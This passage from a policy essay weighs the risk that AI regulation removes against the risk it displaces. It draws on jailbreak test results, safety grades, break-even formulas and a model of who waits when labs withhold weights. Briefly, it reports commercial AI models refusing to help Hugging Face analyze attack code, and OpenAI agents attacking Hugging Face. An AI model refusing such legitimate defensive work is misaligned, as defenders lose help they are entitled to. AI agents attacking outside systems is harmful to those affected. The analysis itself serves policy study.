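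These are large differences, though CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. It also ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, so the results leave out any filters a hosting company might add. The test is therefore fairer for people who download the model than for customers of a host that adds filters. CAISI measured how the models responded to attacks, not how often anyone was harmed.

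The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 ratings cover companies' wider safety practices:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

None of the three Chinese companies had then published a safety framework comparable to those of the top US labs. Gomes cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025. But xAI and Meta scored about as badly overall as the Chinese labs, although both are American companies that US regulators can easily reach. The ratings also favor companies that publish a lot, so a careful but secretive lab would get a low grade.

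Both assessments are about a year old, and every company in them has since released new models. Together, they suggest that moving work from Anthropic or OpenAI to DeepSeek would weaken safeguards, while moving it from Meta to DeepSeek might make less difference. A heavily scrutinized lab can also cause a serious incident, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The danger also depends on what users do with the model. A Chinese model's weak safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks matter little if Shopify uses it to help merchants write product descriptions, but they matter a lot if an extortion gang switches to it because an American lab closed the gang's account. The gang might cause most of the harm from switching even if it accounts for a tiny share of the tokens that move to Chinese models.

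### How far behind are open-weight models?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the US frontier on average since 2023. The gap varies by task. According to Kitson, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 matched leading US models on some cybersecurity tests by July. Yet Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

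A gap like this limits what users can gain by switching. Someone who wants help with routine code loses little by using an open-weight model, but someone who wants the most advanced hacking ability has to wait until open models catch up. The risk a lab avoids by holding back a model therefore depends partly on how long that wait is.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help developers catch up faster. Zhou reports that Anthropic accused outsiders of doing this to its Claude models on an industrial scale, banned tens of thousands of accounts, and introduced defenses that it said cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also urged other American companies to adopt similar defenses, because copiers would otherwise move to less protected services. Such a move would be displacement among closed US labs, with no government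 rule involved.

### Two arguments about restriction

Abiri and Gomes draw different lessons from how quickly AI spreads. In Abiri's account, the case for dropping safety rules to win an AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three assumptions:

- Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears.
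- Regulation slows innovation substantially. He answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and cites research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- A faster country is a safer one. He argues that deregulation would instead make disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

His reply on lasting leads is the strongest of the three, and the progress of Chinese models in 2026 is consistent with it. His evidence on innovation is mixed. He writes that investment flows toward regulated markets, but after GDPR, venture deals in the EU fell relative to those in the United States. Rapid diffusion also weakens his side's case, because domestic rules can't keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long if foreign labs reproduce it within months. Those rules can still reduce accidents at home and give defenders time to prepare.

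Gomes warns that restricting access without offering an alternative displaces risk, and considers two other policies. The first is for governments to combine restrictions with subsidized, monitored cloud services, which keeps more of the activity where auditors can see it. The second, which Gomes prefers, is to allow wide distribution of weights but build checks into the chips that run them.

The warning is plausible because unsupervised models are easy to use. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs can run compressed versions on an ordinary computer. But a large supply of models doesn't prove that restrictions create the demand for them. Open-weight use on OpenRouter rose sharply even though, except for the few weeks in June, private companies in the United States were free to use both open and closed models. Gomes's preferred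 solution also has a gap, because chips already in use lack the proposed checks.

A government could accept both arguments, because Abiri mostly defends oversight of developers and Gomes warns against cutting off users. It could require audits of large labs and also fund a cheap, monitored service for universities and small firms. Most ordinary users would have little reason to avoid it. Gomes concedes that people who evade oversight would still go elsewhere, and their departure adds the most risk.

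## When displaced risk outweighs the risk removed

Total risk can fall even if rules displace some AI work. Paz warns that harm may grow elsewhere, "sometimes with greater intensity and less accountability", but total risk falls unless that added harm cancels the safety gained. We can calculate the break-even point with simple arithmetic.

### The break-even point

The account below is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses four quantities:

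- s is the share by which rules cut the risk of each unit of activity among those who stay.
- d is the displaced share.
- m is the replacement rate.
- k is the risk of a unit of displaced activity, compared with an average unit before the rules.

Suppose 100 projects each carry one unit of risk. New rules lead 10 to leave and cut the risk of the other 90 by 30%, to a total of 63 units. Total risk then rises only if the work that left produces more than 37 units elsewhere. If all 10 projects reappear, they would have to be, on average, more than 3.7 times as risky as before. If only five reappear, they would have to be more than 7.4 times as risky on average.

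In general, with the original risk set at 1, total risk is (1 − d)(1 − s) + dmk. It exceeds the original risk when mk is above 1 − s + s/d.

| Safety gain (s) | Displaced share (d) | Break-even mk | Break-even k if half the work reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.95 | 11.9 |

Rules backfire most easily when they improve safety only slightly or displace a lot of activity. A disclosure law may resemble the last row, with a small gain in safety and very little displacement. The displaced activity would then have to become much more dangerous for the law to do more harm than good.

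The result depends heavily on how one measures activity. The apps that left Google's store around the time GDPR took effect made up about a third of all apps but only 3.3% of usage. With s at 0.3, the break-even mk would be 1.6 based on the number of apps and 9.8 based on usage.

Nobody has measured k for AI. In the US government's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with malicious requests about 12 times as often as American models did. That ratio may not equal k, because harm may not rise in proportion to compliance. A weaker model's answer may be less useful to an attacker, who might also have found the same information elsewhere.

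An average k can also be misleading. If 99 of 100 displaced users are no more dangerous than before and one is 500 times as dangerous, the average is about 6. Rules that stop that one user from leaving, or help catch him afterward, would do more good than rules that stop the other 99 from leaving.

The formula can also overstate the damage, because it assumes that the projects that leave carried average risk before they moved. Suppose the 10 projects that left had carried two units of risk each and now carry 2.5 each. The other 90 then carried only 80 of the original 100 units. A 30% cut reduces those 80 units to 56, and the displaced projects add 25, for a total of 81. The formula gives 88 because it assumes that the 90 remaining projects originally carried 90 units.

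### Child seats on airplanes

Children under two may fly on a parent's lap in the US. Safety advocates wanted to require a separate child seat, and aviation regulators weighed the risk this would remove against the risk it would displace. Families would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated that requiring child seats on planes would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. But the rule would increase total deaths if more than about 5% to 10% of families drove instead of flying (the main estimate was 5.4%).

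Their inputs imply about 5.4 deaths a year among these families if all of them fly and 13.2 if all of them drive, so k is about 2.4. The seats would prevent 0.4 of the 5.4 deaths, which makes s about 0.075. Every family that switches still makes the trip, so m is 1. The break-even displaced share is therefore about 5%.

Eight years later, the case against the rule was stronger. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) assumed that about 14% of families would drive instead of flying. It estimated 72 additional deaths over ten years, compared with about one infant saved. Since the extra deaths are proportional to the number of families who drive, the benefit would disappear if only 0.2% of families switched to driving. The threshold fell mainly because flying had become so safe that the seats would prevent very few deaths.

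The 14% is an assumption based on how travelers respond to prices, and it includes a guess that a third of families would drive on trips under 500 miles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had rejected an earlier FAA analysis because it thought the analysis overestimated how many travelers would switch to driving. But the conclusion would hold even if the 2011 estimate were five times too high.

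AI regulators cannot be as confident as the FAA, which knew the death rates for flying and driving and was seriously unsure only about how many families would switch. For AI, s and k are as uncertain as d. The aviation case also suggests a way to avoid the problem. If the extra seat cost families almost nothing, few would drive. An AI regulator could similarly pay for small developers' safety tests instead of dropping the requirement.

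### Judging the next layer

When a government already has several rules, adding another with small effects lowers total risk if the increase it causes in s, divided by the increase it causes in d, exceeds (mk − 1 + s)/(1 − d).

Suppose existing rules give s = 0.3 and d = 0.1, and mk is 2. The ratio must then be above about 1.44, so for each percentage point of activity the new rule drives away, it must add about one and a half points of safety among those who stay.

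| Rules | s | d | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Existing rules | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Existing rules and a largely duplicate report | 0.305 | 0.11 | 0.839 |
| Existing rules and an outside audit | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.799 |

In this example the duplicate report raises total risk slightly, while the audit is worthwhile even though it drives away just as much work. The rules as a whole still leave the world safer than having none. So defenders can't justify a new rule by showing that the whole set works, and harm from the newest rule doesn't give critics a case for repealing the set.

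Later rules must meet a higher threshold. If s reaches 0.5 and d reaches 0.2, the required ratio rises from 1.44 to 1.88, because the existing rules had made each departing project safer and more safety is lost when it leaves. The gains also tend to shrink when several checks miss the same problems. This supports the critics' view that the accumulation of rules matters.

Displacement can also reduce risk. If m is 0.4 and k is 1.5, mk is 0.6, which is less than the risk of 0.7 that each unit of activity carries under the existing rules. A new rule that added no safety and only drove work away would then lower total risk. It might still be a bad rule, because the formula ignores the value of the work that disappears. Under the formula, a ban on all AI would reduce risk to zero if none of the work reappeared.

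For many actual proposals, both changes are probably tiny. A fourth state that copied California's safety framework would add little safety and drive away few developers, so a regulator could not say confidently whether the ratio was above or below 1.44. An audit or licensing rule is easier to judge because its effects are larger.

### When one actor can cause the disaster

The formula adds up risk across all activity. This works for harms such as fraud, where twice as many scams do roughly twice as much damage, but less well for a catastrophe that a single developer could cause.

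*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods by whether their total supply is the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest one. For example, a sea wall protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch, while one laboratory that finds a vaccine can supply everyone.

AI risk could follow any of these patterns. Suppose ten labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Rules cut the chance to 1% at nine of them, but the tenth moves somewhere with no oversight and its chance rises to 10%.

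| What the danger depends on | Which lab leaves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten labs, added together | Any one | 20% | 19% |
| Only the least careful lab | Any one | 2% | 10% |
| Only the most capable lab | A less capable one | 2% | 1% |
| Only the most capable lab | The most capable one | 2% | 10% |

The same rules and departure can therefore lower the danger slightly, halve it or multiply it by five, depending on which labs the danger comes from. Regulators can ignore nearly all displacement if the danger comes only from the most capable lab and that lab stays, but one departure can outweigh all the improvements elsewhere if the danger comes from the least careful lab.

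The most capable lab probably matters most for dangers that only the newest models pose, such as losing control of a system more capable than any before it. Once many developers can build such a model, the least careful developer matters more. Displacement that is harmless this year could therefore be dangerous in three years.

Risks may also overlap instead of adding up. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A player who starts gains 1, and the process does expected damage r to both players.

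If the damage adds up, each player loses 2r from two such projects. When r is 0.75, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. When r is 1.5, a player loses more than they gain by starting, so neither should start even if the other does.

The incentives change if a second project adds no further damage. Conitzer compares this to a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles and the house burns down, the other loses nothing more by lighting candles too. With r at 1.5, a player whose rival has already started loses 1.5 by holding back and only 0.5 by joining. But neither player would want to start alone, so it is also possible that both hold back.

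On this assumption, a rule that stops one lab removes no risk if another lab continues the same project. Driving a lab abroad adds no risk if the project abroad would have gone ahead anyway. The shares d and m then matter much less than whether everyone stops. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes and regards not starting as the natural default.

The number of people who can act alone matters too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that if several well-meaning agents each decide independently whether to take a step that affects everyone, the step will be taken more often than is best. In Armstrong's (2016) example, the country with the most optimistic estimate of a project to alter the climate would start it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to AI firms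 and concludes that they need ways to share information and police one another.

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23%. With 20 it is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. If regulation moves activity from one closed lab to open weights, risk could therefore rise out of proportion to the amount of activity moved, because many more people could then decide alone whether to go ahead.

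The opposite problem arises if any of several authorities can veto a project. The most pessimistic authority then decides, and it blocks good projects too often. Separate approval requirements in several states could create such vetoes, but disclosure laws do not.

### What delay is worth

The formula also compares only two moments, before and after the rules, but a rule can reduce harm by postponing a danger, even if all the displaced work eventually reappears. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats timing as a goal in itself, defining "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AI systems above a given capability level.

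Suppose a new model will make it easy to break into vulnerable computers, and defenders fix a tenth of the computers that are still vulnerable each month. If the model's release is delayed by four months, about 66% of them will still be vulnerable when it is released. If harm is proportional to the number of vulnerable computers, the delay prevents about a third of it. If nobody fixes anything, the same attacks happen four months later.

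So how companies use the time from a slowdown matters as much as how long the slowdown lasts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that recent slowdowns by AI companies were a good first step, but that companies need to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

Delay also has costs, since patients and businesses wait longer for useful products. And a rule may delay the wrong people.

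### Commey's model of who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the most detailed treatment of this problem, considers a lab deciding whether to release the weights of a model useful for both attack and defense. If the lab withholds them, other people look for substitutes. They might develop their own model, steal the weights, copy the model through distillation, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release.

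Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate of finding an adequate substitute, so the average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate. The rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and well-funded criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, who include hospitals and volunteer software maintainers.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
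| Chance of having one after a year of withholding | 61% | 50% |
| Increase in that chance if the lab had released the model | 39 points | 50 points |

The last two rows are calculated from the rates. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ, its chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would have removed that gap, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, release gives more additional capability to the group that finds substitutes more slowly.

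The model also adds up access over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. At the 35% yearly discount rate that Commey uses, withholding leaves adversaries with 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders with 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. By this measure, withholding favors adversaries whenever their access rate is higher than the defenders', whatever the discount rate.

Such a gap between the groups is plausible. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it. A government can afford that many chips more easily than a small hospital can. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from tools that its adversaries still use.

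Hugging Face ran into a related problem while investigating the July attack. According to Commey, its staff first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyze the attackers' code because their safeguards treated it as dangerous. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. Safeguards can therefore obstruct defenders, though one incident doesn't show how often this happens.

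### Why the access result does not favor release

It would be easy to conclude that labs should publish their models. Commey rejects that inference for several reasons.

Many would-be attackers lack the skill or money to find a substitute, so their rate of substitution is close to zero. Withholding therefore keeps nearly the whole capability from them, while release gives it to them at once. Release is also hard to undo, and defenders are protected only after they have used their access to develop working patches and users have installed them.

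A model may also be more useful for attack than for defense. In Commey's main example, its direct usefulness is 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. Releasing the model therefore adds more capability to adversaries than to defenders over periods shorter than about seven months, even though adversaries find substitutes faster. It adds more to defenders only over longer periods.

The rates could be reversed. If adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release would add almost four times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year.

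Commey scores four policies to weigh these effects together. Less negative scores are better. The last column shows how often each policy scored best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the lab or another controlled channel | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
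| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on which assumptions one tries, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions vary over a narrow range and in 32.3% when they vary over a wide one. It is also best much more often when casual misuse is severe. Its share is 38.2% in the quarter of combinations with the most misuse and 2.5% in the quarter with the least.

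Early access for defenders is attractive because it can delay attackers without delaying the people who fix flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Attackers need only one working exploit, whereas defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Releasing the same AI model to both sides leaves defenders at that disadvantage, while releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start. Mozilla used an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

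But a head start is useful only if defenders work faster than adversaries find substitutes. With the rates in Commey's main example, a typical defender has about a 70% chance of deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute during a one-year window. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance would be 11%, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it. Ending the window when defenders have installed tested patches would make more sense than ending it on a fixed date.

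The numbers in the model are illustrative, and nobody has measured the two main rates. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in its 2025 tests. This gap measures when models appeared, not when a particular group could use them. The illustrative model also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, although a single open-weight release could supply both on the same day.

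Commey also notes that a lab's preference for controlled access or open release is a poor guide to which is safer. Controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, and open release can help a company win customers while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

The model applies most directly to bans, licensing and long approval periods, which keep an AI system from people who would use it. Regulators who want such a rule should be able to name the group they expect to delay and estimate how soon that group would find a substitute. Incident reports and published safety frameworks don't restrict access for attackers or defenders, so the access result is not a reason to oppose these measures.
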